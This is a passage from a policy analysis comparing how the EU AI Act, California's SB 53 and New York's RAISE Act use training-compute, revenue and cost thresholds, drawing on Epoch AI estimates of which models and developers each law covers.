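The EU total passes 10^26 before release, while the narrower American total passes it only with the update. If California and New York count synthetic data, their totals equal the EU total in this example. The model exceeds the EU's actual threshold of 10^25 early in pre-training.

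The developer's plans also affect the result in California, because intended compute counts once training begins. If the developer planned the update from the start, it probably became a frontier developer when it began training. If it decided on the update only after release, it became one at that point, and the updated version would be its first frontier model.

These differences are small compared with the uncertainty of the estimates. The synthetic data accounts for about 5% of the total, while the Commission tolerates an error of 30%. A developer this close to the threshold cannot be confident which side it is on under any of the counting rules. The differences would matter more if synthetic data accounted for a third or half of a model's compute.

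### When another company modifies the model

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. Like the threshold of 10^23 FLOP, this criterion is indicative. It is meant to identify modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

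A third of Llama 3.1 405B's original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. It expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present, and its *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

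A company that cannot find out or estimate the original compute uses a fixed number instead. If the original model has systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Otherwise it is a third of 10^23. The rule is harsh on companies that modify the largest closed models. If the original took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to 10^26 to modify it, but one that does not know can use only about 3.3 × 10^24, about a thirtieth as much.

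If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification and the data used to make it. If the original has systemic risk, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the new provider takes on all the duties for models with systemic risk.

A modification can also push a smaller model over the threshold. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A modifier that adds 4 × 10^24 uses more than a third of the original compute and becomes a provider. The European count includes the compute used to train the original model, so the total is 1.3 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. If the modifier adds only 2 × 10^24, the total is still above 10^25, but the modifier is not normally a provider and the original company trained a model below the threshold, so neither would have to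 notify the Commission.

The American laws set no separate compute threshold for those who modify an existing model, though SB 1047, the vetoed California predecessor to SB 53, would have. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

To be a frontier developer under the current laws, as Gluck summarises them, the person who trains a model must intend to use at least 10^26 operations. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Neither company has used 10^26 operations itself, so on a literal reading neither is a frontier developer. A regulator could argue that the second company must add the original run to its own count, because the definition of a frontier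 model includes that run. In Europe the second company would be a provider, because it used more than a third of the original compute.

### Who checks the figures

All of these counts start with the developer's own records. In Europe, the provider submits its estimate to the Commission and must document the computational resources it used. In California and New York, the developer first decides for itself whether its model has passed 10^26 operations. Gluck's list of what the transparency report contains includes no compute figure. New York will publish a list of large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, so outsiders can see which companies accept that the law applies to them. Outsiders will find it harder to identify a company that should have filed but did not.

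Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute if its developer publishes enough information, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, but few others do. Erben and colleagues found that, of the companies that had released reasoning models by 2025, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or compute.

The EU has the stronger formal powers to check a developer's figures. The AI Office was due to gain powers on 2 August 2026 to demand technical documentation and commission independent evaluations of a model, according to an article by Joel Christoph of the Harvard Kennedy School, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. Companies that do not comply risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover. The AI Office has said it will continue to rely mainly on technical dialogues with companies and use its formal powers where those dialogues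 prove insufficient.

Evaluation results cannot directly show how much compute went into a model. Erben and colleagues suggest treating unusually strong performance as a reason to investigate, but better data or methods could also explain it. Comparing the hardware estimate with the estimate from parameters and tokens is a more direct test, because a developer would have to falsify both sets of records consistently to understate its compute. Cloud companies' usage data could provide separate evidence, but it is unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators access to it, and this check would not cover developers that own their data centres.

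Employees may be the best source of information about training runs that a company has not declared. California protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation of the law to the authorities, and failing to count part of a training run could be one. The RAISE Act contains no such protection.

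## Revenue and cost qualifiers

In both California and New York, two developers that train identical models with 2 × 10^26 operations can have very different duties, because those duties also depend on the developer's revenue. A revenue qualifier limits duties to developers whose yearly revenue exceeds a stated amount. A cost qualifier limits them to models or developers for which spending on training compute exceeds a stated amount. Legislators in both states tried a cost qualifier before settling on a revenue qualifier.

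Revenue is a proxy for a company's ability to bear duties, such as writing a safety framework and paying for outside evaluations, and doesn't measure anything about the model. Training cost is a proxy for the model's scale, so a cost condition works much like a compute threshold, except that it moves with prices. By Clark's 2024 estimate, a run of 10^26 operations cost about $104 million, so a cost condition of $100 million excluded almost no models beyond those the compute threshold already excluded. If compute prices halved, the same run would cost $52 million, and a developer could use about 1.9 × 10^26 operations before meeting the cost condition.

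Cost is also harder to establish than revenue. Companies already record their revenue for tax and accounting purposes, although a private company need not publish it. But a developer that owns its chips has no invoice for a training run, so someone has to decide how to price an hour of chip use and whether to count failed runs and experiments. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that narrow rules would let developers keep substantial parts of their work out of the total. It objects, for example, to excluding recomputation, which the European Commission's count excludes.

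### Duties in the two tiers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives every frontier developer these duties, whatever its revenue:

- It must publish a transparency report with basic facts when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model.
- It must report critical safety incidents to the state.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk.
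- It must not silence or punish employees who work on safety and disclose serious dangers or violations of the law.

A large frontier developer must also do the following:

- It must write, publish and follow a framework on ten topics, including its capability thresholds, cybersecurity, internal governance and use of outside evaluators. It reviews the framework every year and publishes any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.
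- It must add summaries of its risk assessments and their results to each transparency report.
- It must send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework.
- It must give employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns.

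The tiers differ more than these lists suggest, because only large frontier developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A smaller frontier developer that never publishes its transparency report breaks the law, but this section sets no fine for it. Employees can still sue over retaliation, and a court can award them lawyers' fees. Otherwise, the lower tier depends largely on developers choosing to comply.

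New York divides the duties it shares with California at the same revenue threshold. Only large frontier developers must file New York's disclosure statements and pay the charge for the new office's costs, neither of which California requires. New York bases its public list of developers on those statements, so the list will not help outsiders find frontier developers with revenue below $500 million.

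### How the money tests changed

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, targeted models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Critics objected that a growing number of ordinary models would exceed that threshold as compute prices fell. A later amendment tried to solve this problem by covering only models whose compute also cost at least $100 million (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*).

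SB 1047 would have imposed much heavier duties than SB 53 does. Before training a model, developers would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Training cost would also have determined the maximum penalties, which were 10% of a model's compute cost for a first offence and 30% for later ones. For a model with a compute cost of $100 million, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

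Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the most expensive and largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned a group of experts, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out their conclusions.

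Early 2025 versions of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and defined a developer as someone who had trained a foundation model with computing power costing at least $100 million. The version of 8 July 2025 dropped this cost condition and defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Eight days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a revenue condition of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). All the bill's duties fell on large developers, so a startup with revenue below $100 million would have had none.

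The amendments of 5 September raised the sum to $500 million. The committee's analysis for its September hearing, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the increase among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns, but gives no calculation for the new figure. Other changes removed the independent audits due to begin in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

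The same amendments created the lower tier, so they reduced duties for some developers and added them for others. A frontier developer with revenue of $200 million went from full duties to basic ones, and one with $20 million went from none to basic ones. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Senate passed an earlier version by 37 votes to 0 in May and accepted the final text by 29 to 8 on 13 September.

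New York's RAISE Act also began with a cost test. As the legislature passed it in June 2025, the act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. It counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its compute cost exceeded $5 million. At Clark's 2024 prices, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold, so this clause could have covered models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. The March 2026 amendments dropped the cost conditions and the clause on distilled models, and adopted California's revenue test.

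The amendment reduced some developers' duties and extended the law to others. A laboratory that spent $300 million on training but earned little would have had the full duties under the original text, and now has only the basic ones. The original law would not have covered a developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations for $60 million, but the amended law places it in the lower tier.

| Version | Compute condition | Money condition |
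|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version, 2024 (vetoed) | Above 10^26 operations | Compute cost of the model above $100 million |
| SB 53, early 2025 | None | Compute cost of a foundation model of at least $100 million |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Above 10^26 operations | None |
| SB 53, committee amendments of 16 July 2025 | Above 10^26 operations | Yearly revenue above $100 million for any duties |
| SB 53, from 5 September 2025 | Above 10^26 operations | Yearly revenue above $500 million for the upper tier |
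| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Above 10^26 operations, or distilled from a frontier model | Compute cost above $100 million, or $5 million for a distilled model |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Above 10^26 operations | Yearly revenue above $500 million for the upper tier |

Illinois' SB 315 of 2026 also contains a revenue test. In August 2026, ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, counted three states with statutes on frontier safety frameworks (ARI 2026). Illinois is probably the third, in which case all three use revenue to help decide which developers have duties.

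### Four developers under the revenue rule

California's revenue test counts the revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. Four hypothetical developers illustrate what the test covers. Each has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which would have cost about $310 million at Clark's prices. The analysis follows California's text, but New York's law shares the definition and should usually give the same results.

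A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors and sells almost nothing is a frontier developer but not a large one, because ordinary accounting treats investors' money as capital, not revenue. It doesn't have to write a safety framework, although it could easily afford to. A cost qualifier of $100 million would have worked better here, because the laboratory's revenue doesn't reflect its ability to bear duties. The result changes if one investor controls the laboratory, because that investor's revenue then counts too. The statute does not define control, so a large minority stake with special voting rights could lead to a dispute.

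A frontier AI laboratory that earns $10 million a year is a large frontier developer if it belongs to a retail group that earns $20 billion, because the group's revenue counts even if it comes from groceries. This rule stops a rich company from avoiding the upper tier by moving its training to a small subsidiary. The timing is less clear if the group buys the laboratory mid-year. The laboratory enters the upper tier on the day of the purchase if the definition refers to its present affiliates, but may not enter until January if it refers to last year's affiliates.

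Whether a state-funded laboratory meets the revenue threshold depends on the form of the state's money. Payments under a contract for services are revenue, while a purchase of shares is not. Grants are harder to classify because non-profit organisations usually record them as revenue, but the statute doesn't define "gross revenues". If a government controls the laboratory, someone could argue that the government is an affiliate and that its tax receipts count. A court would have to decide whether a government is a "person" within the definition of an affiliate, and might hesitate to treat taxes as revenue. Commercial companies controlled by the same state could more plausibly be affiliates. A laboratory with a budget of billions could therefore fall into either tier.

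A company that earns $300 million in 2026, passes $500 million in August 2027 and ends that year with $800 million stays in the lower tier throughout 2027, because only its 2026 revenue counts. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028 and needs a published framework from that day, since the section on frameworks allows no extra time to write one. If its revenue falls to $400 million in 2028, it leaves the upper tier on 1 January 2029. A fast-growing company knows months in advance that it will enter the upper tier, but it can release a powerful model before then.

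California's definition does not adjust the $500 million for inflation. At 3% inflation a year, that sum would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years, so the test would gradually cover smaller companies. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. New York uses the same figure, but a change in one state's law would not carry over to the other's.

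### No revenue floor in Europe

In the EU, all four of these developers would have the same duties once they placed their models on the market. The AI Act has no revenue floor for models with systemic risk, so even a startup with no income must evaluate and secure such a model. The Commission can also designate models below 10^25 FLOP, and the criteria in Annex XIII include the cost of training and the model's reach, but not the provider's revenue.

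The maximum European fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover (revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum only when turnover exceeds €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. California's penalty is $1 million per violation, regardless of the company's size.

The Act also gives smaller companies some relief. For example, small and medium-sized companies can use simplified documentation for high-risk systems and face lower maximum fines for some violations. The Act's preamble also calls for simpler ways for small providers of general-purpose models to comply. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, extended some of this relief to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps. None of these measures exempts a provider from the systemic-risk duties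 altogether.

The European size tests have a weakness similar to the American one. The EU 
counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A laboratory with 200 employees, €5 billion in the bank and hardly any sales would qualify because of its low turnover, as long as no larger company owns a substantial share of it. It could then claim reliefs that the EU designed for companies with few resources, though it would still have the main duties.

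### Regulating developers instead of models

SB 53 uses revenue only to distinguish among developers that already meet a compute threshold. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the developer's characteristics should decide whether the law applies at all, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced, general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the law could instead count only spending on compute.

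Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in part that training compute is too weak a guide to a model's capabilities. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers, could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although its training compute was almost certainly below 10^26 operations. It can also be hard to decide which compute to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer who uses a regulated model to discover a better design, then uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the law should cover the new model because a regulated model helped to create it.

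They also reject the alternative of regulating models once they show dangerous capabilities. Experts do not agree on how to measure many of these capabilities, and developers would have a reason not to look for them if finding them led to regulation. A threshold based on a company's spending does not create that incentive.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's other main argument is that many risks do not come from a single model. A developer might fail to protect an algorithmic secret that a foreign government could use to build its own models. It might employ someone who sabotages its safety systems, or run dozens of small models together as one powerful system. A law based on the properties of individual models would miss these problems. They compare AI developers to banks. American law often regulates banks as institutions because their products change quickly and one failure in a bank's procedures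 can make a safe product risky. Drug law, by contrast, concentrates on individual products, which change much more slowly.

They add that a spending test would need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Legislators without technical training could also follow those changes more easily.

A spending test would handle some of the invented developers better than California's revenue test. The laboratory with $5 billion from investors would be covered as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year. The retail group's grocery sales would not matter, since only its spending on AI would count. A growing company could be covered without waiting for the next calendar year. However, someone would have to decide which salaries, chips and experiments belong to "covered" research. Under the sample text, this depends partly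 on the purpose of the work, which a company can dispute more easily than its total revenue.

Ball and Ramakrishnan answer the objection that a company could divide its spending among several subsidiaries. They reply that courts and regulators already disregard such arrangements in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. This reply is convincing, and SB 53's rule on affiliates applies the same idea to revenue.

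They concede that they "do not have any very good answer" for models from small developers that are well behind the frontier but could still help people make biological weapons. If such models existed, a law for the biggest spenders would not address most of the danger. Restricting who may own or use them could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. They still think the leading developers would need their own rules, because the most advanced systems would pose additional risks.

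The paper also discusses a mixed approach, in which a compute threshold determines which developers are covered but the duties apply to their activities as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a possible intermediate step, and SB 53 comes close to it. A large frontier developer's framework has to cover governance, security and internal use, and its regular summaries of internal risks do not depend on a release. The transparency reports do depend on releases, so someone has to decide when a changed model counts as "substantially modified", which is a question entity-based regulation is supposed to avoid. California lets large frontier developers set their own criteria for this in their frameworks. Smaller frontier developers have no framework, so the statute gives them no guidance on the question.

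### The California Report's four kinds of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion about tests of company size. They define a threshold as a simple rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity. Their report distinguishes four kinds of threshold and classes training compute under cost because compute is a resource the developer spends.

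| What the threshold measures | Example from another field | When the developer knows the figure | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as its headcount or revenue | Businesses with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from US rules on recording work injuries | Before training, if the test uses a past year | Misses small developers of powerful models; can include large companies that are only exploring AI |
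| Cost, such as training compute or money | The Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Before training, as an estimate | Predicts risk poorly and needs frequent updates |
| The model, such as its results in tests of dangerous abilities | US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million | After training | Experts do not agree on which evaluations to trust |
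| Impact, such as the number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with 45 million users | After release | Developers may lack the data, especially for models anyone can download |

The report recommends starting from the law's purpose when choosing a threshold. For example, a threshold based on results in cyberattack tests suits a law against misuse, while one based on the number of users suits a law about disruption across society. The next considerations are how early a developer can know where it stands relative to the threshold, how easily it can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checks matter because companies may wrongly decide that a law does not apply to them. The report cites an earlier New York AI law that let companies judge this for themselves, which may have led to widespread failure to comply.

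On these grounds, the report advises against using compute alone, though it accepts compute as an easily applied initial filter. It describes evaluations and measures of impact as more promising for managing risk, once better methods and data exist. It calls general tests of the developer's size "generally undesirable" at present. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build an influential model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by measures such as headcount.

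A month after the report appeared, the Assembly committee added a test of the developer's size to SB 53, a bill it said would carry out the report's recommendations. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations quoted the warning in a joint letter and argued that the law should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They said the September text covered only developers with at least $500 million in revenue, but this overlooks the lower tier. Large companies also have a commercial reason to oppose a test that spares their smaller competitors. Anthropic, by contrast, supported the bill and argued that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not carry unnecessary burdens.

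The report gives the committee a partial defence, because it says an exemption based on headcount or revenue may be appropriate if the purpose is to encourage startups. The legislature stated such a purpose in SB 53. Combining revenue with compute also answers half of the report's objection, because a large retailer that is only experimenting with AI stays outside the law unless it trains a model above 10^26 operations.

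The other half remains, but the revenue test causes only part of it. A small company that builds a strong model with 10^25 operations falls below the compute threshold in the American laws, so removing the revenue test would not bring it under them. The revenue test matters only for developers that can pay for a run above 10^26 operations but earn less than $500 million a year. Few companies are in that position, and those that are usually depend on wealthy investors or a government, so they are poor candidates for an exemption meant for companies with few resources. Applying the full duties to developers that exceed either $500 million in revenue or a stated level of yearly AI spending would cover most of them and still exempt startups below both levels.

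## Which models and developers each law covers

By mid-2025, about 33 publicly known models had probably passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but only two or three had passed the American threshold of 10^26. Both groups have almost certainly grown since, but outsiders cannot tell by how much because the leading developers publish too little about their newest models.

### Counting the models

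The figure of 33 comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a database of AI models. Its researchers looked through recent releases by companies with enough chips for a large training run, models with high scores on common benchmarks, and popular models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They estimated each candidate's training compute from the available information. Epoch rates its estimates for nine of the 33 models as high-precision, usually because the developer had published the number of parameters and the amount of data. It rates 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure. Epoch includes OpenAI's o1, for instance, because OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough chips for a run of this size.

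When a developer discloses too little, Epoch often estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to score for models with known compute, then uses the curve to estimate the new model's compute. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method put it at 1.5 × 10^25. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Epoch estimates at 1.6 × 10^25 each, could also be below the threshold. Epoch identified another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out being above it, so as many as 55 models could have been above it in mid-2025.

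Press counts from spring 2026 differ from this list. In April, Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor's blog, credited Epoch with a count of 12 "notable" models above 10^25. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) does separate out notable models, including those that are highly cited or expensive to train, but most models of this size should qualify, so the label explains little of the gap. The 33 models come from 12 developers, so the blog may have confused the two numbers, though this is a guess. Epoch's list is the better guide because it gives a reason for including each model.

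Even an accurate list would not show which models' providers currently have duties in Europe. Epoch includes models that may not be offered there, and one of them, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch listed it. Nearly all the others were released before 2 August 2025, and providers of any that were on the EU market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The providers that must already comply are mostly those of newer models, which the list does not cover. The European Commission could fill this gap with the list of systemic-risk models that the AI Act requires, but it does not appear to have published one.

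Only two of the 33 models have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and rates that estimate as high-precision. It puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold, but an error of average size could mean the true figure is above it. On another page, Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In September 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch still described this as the largest known training run.

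No public estimate of training compute has been found for the closed models that the leading companies released in 2026. Which of them exceed 10^26 operations must therefore be partly inferred, mainly from how many chips the companies have. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, that many chips would perform 10^26 operations in about two days. A company with a tenth of this capacity could do it in about three weeks.

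A company that can afford such a run may not use one for every new model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch's finding that OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments, and it had found ways to improve its models with less compute. It is therefore safer to infer that a large company has trained some model above 10^26 than that a particular model is above it. Under the American laws, one such model is enough to make the company a frontier developer.

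### Forecasts for 2028

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP. It first estimates the compute of the largest training run in each future year from investment, chip performance and the length of the run. It then assumes that the compute of other models, relative to the largest, will be distributed much as it has been since 2010. It counts models that share a pre-training run as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, are a single model.

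Epoch's median projection is 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 80 by 2028. Its low scenario, in which investment levels off after disappointing progress, has about 10 by 2027. Its high scenario, in which investment booms and spreads to more developers, has 80 by 2027.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) also forecasts the number of models above the EU threshold of 10^25. It starts from about 30 publicly available models above that threshold in April 2025, two of them above 10^26. Claude Opus 4 came out in May, so the second model above 10^26 must have been a different one, possibly GPT-4.5. The paper forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, which implies growth of roughly 40% to 90% a year.

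These forecasts are hard to compare with what has happened. Public estimates put only Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 above 10^26, far fewer than the 10 models Epoch projected by 2026. But Epoch's list ends in mid-2025, and developers have become more secretive, so the shortfall may only reflect missing information. For the EU threshold, the best evidence is Bertuzzi's report in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months. The count would rise by about 17 between April 2026 and April 2027 at 40% annual growth, and by about 50 at 90%. If that expectation was right, the count is growing at close to 90% a year or faster.

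Both forecasts count models, but the American laws impose duties on developers. Ten new models could add as many as ten frontier developers, or none if they all come from a company already counted as one. Epoch lists forecasting the number of developers as a task for future research.

### Compute and revenue together

The grid below shows which laws cover a developer at each combination of compute and revenue. It assumes that the developer's largest model is general-purpose and offered in both the EU and New York, and that New York's law has taken effect.

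| Training compute of the largest model | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^25 | EU: ordinary duties for general-purpose models. California and New York: no duties | EU: ordinary duties for general-purpose models. California and New York: no duties |
| Between 10^25 and 10^26 | EU: systemic-risk duties, unless the provider rebuts the presumption. California and New York: no duties | EU: systemic-risk duties, unless the provider rebuts the presumption. California and New York: no duties |
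| Above 10^26 | EU: systemic-risk duties, unless the provider rebuts the presumption. California and New York: basic duties of a frontier developer | EU: systemic-risk duties, unless the provider rebuts the presumption. California and New York: full duties of a large frontier developer |

Revenue makes a difference only in the bottom row. In the top row, the Commission can still designate a model.

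The top row contains by far the most models. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose. Only about a tenth of them were above 10^25. The AI Office's first formal requests for information, sent on 29 August 2026, also suggest that many companies have the ordinary duties. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Another set, on safety and security, reportedly went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models, but the Commission has not named them.

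### Where real models fall

DeepSeek-V3 belongs in the top row. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If later training accounted for 20% of R1's total, R1 took about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. R1, which drew worldwide attention in early 2025, therefore falls outside both American laws, and the Commission could impose systemic-risk duties only by designating it. These figures do not cover DeepSeek's later models.

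Some developers work out for themselves where they fall under the EU rules. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continual learning for "sovereign AI", uses the EU's hardware-based method to estimate 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger of its two models. The total would have been 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP even if the chips had run at full speed throughout. If the developer started from someone else's model, that model's compute counts too, but under the one-third rule an addition this small would not normally make the developer the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP.

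The French company Mistral has models in the middle row. Epoch estimates that training Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on its reported training cost and a cloud company's prices, and that training Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25. Both models would fall under the EU's presumption, but neither would make Mistral a frontier developer in California or New York.

Mistral Large 4 is harder to place. It has 49 billion active parameters, and the number of training tokens it would need to reach the EU threshold is:

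10^25 ÷ (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 3.4 × 10^13, or about 34 trillion

That amount is plausible, since another developer trained a model with only 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens. Mistral could also pass the threshold with fewer tokens if it used a lot of compute for reinforcement learning or generating private synthetic data. Mistral Large 4 is very probably below the American threshold, because reaching 10^26 through pre-training alone would take about 340 trillion tokens.

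Grok 4 belongs in the bottom row, on the right. Transformer notes that some people put xAI's largest run at 10^27 FLOP and others closer to 10^26. Epoch's figure of 5 × 10^26 is five times the American threshold. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose revenue from rocket launches and satellite internet is far above $500 million. The company should therefore be subject to the full duties in California, and in New York once its law takes effect, even if Grok earned little.

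Google almost certainly belongs there too, though no published estimate puts one of its models above the threshold. Epoch puts Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and gives no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro or 2.5 Pro. But Google could easily afford to train a model above the threshold. Its parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend $85 billion on capital investment in 2025, and a run of 10^26 operations would cost about 0.12% of that at Clark's 2024 prices.

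### Models between the two thresholds

CSIS concludes that the EU's rules cover more models than any current American state law. In Epoch's list, the difference is very large. Of the 25 models with a compute figure, 21 are clearly between 10^25 and 10^26 and two are above 10^26. The other two, both from the start-up Inflection, are at 1.0 × 10^25, so whether they exceed the EU threshold could depend on rounding. Twelve companies on the list have a model at or above the EU threshold, but only two have a model estimated to be above the American threshold. OpenAI and Google have probably joined those two since, which would narrow the gap between the laws for the largest companies.

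Duties differ most for companies whose largest model falls between the European and American thresholds. Such a company has all the systemic-risk duties in Europe but does not have to publish even a basic transparency report in California or New York. A company like Google also has models in this range, but a larger model probably brings it under the American laws.

These models differ greatly in how advanced they are. GPT-4, which Epoch estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, was at the frontier in 2023 but is now well behind it. The EU threshold is too low for a model like this, although its provider could try to rebut the presumption. The American threshold may be too high for new models in the same range from developers that use compute efficiently.

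GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, may not have been a frontier model under California's definition, which requires more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. If Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, OpenAI pre-trained GPT-5 with less than 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. To pass 10^26, it would have needed at least half as much compute again for later training, such as reinforcement learning. It could have used that much, because Transformer reports that the cost of later training has been approaching that of pre-training.

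### Developers above 10^26 with low revenue

No developer is publicly known to have trained a model above 10^26 operations while earning $500 million or less a year. The only two companies with public estimates above that compute threshold, xAI and Anthropic, both have much higher revenue once affiliates are included. This is weak evidence that no such developer exists, because many companies disclose neither their revenue nor their training compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* describes a database of revenue, funding and compute for many developers, but the database is useful here only for companies that disclose enough.

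The other companies on Epoch's list suggest that the group will stay small for now. Nine of the 12, including the Saudi oil company Aramco, either have revenue far above $500 million or belong to a corporate group that does.

The three exceptions are Inflection, Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, which were all young start-ups when they trained the models on the list. Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus comes closest to the American threshold, at an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. To reach the threshold with a new model, Zhipu would need nearly three times the compute it used for GLM-4-Plus, Mistral almost five times what it used for Mistral Large 2, and Inflection about ten times what it used for its models. As compute becomes cheaper, such companies could cross the compute threshold before their revenue reaches $500 million.

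Under California's rules, a company that publishes a transparency report for a frontier model but no safety framework is probably claiming to be in the lower tier.

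## Why a fixed compute number changes meaning over time

In 2023 a threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered only the most advanced models. It now covers many models that have fallen far behind the frontier, while some capable newer models are below it. Developers use more compute for their largest models each year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. They also improve their training methods, so they can reach a given capability with less compute and stay below the threshold.

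### Larger training runs

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Its 90% confidence interval runs from fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold growth, the frontier moves from the European threshold of 10^25 to the American threshold of 10^26 in about 17 months.

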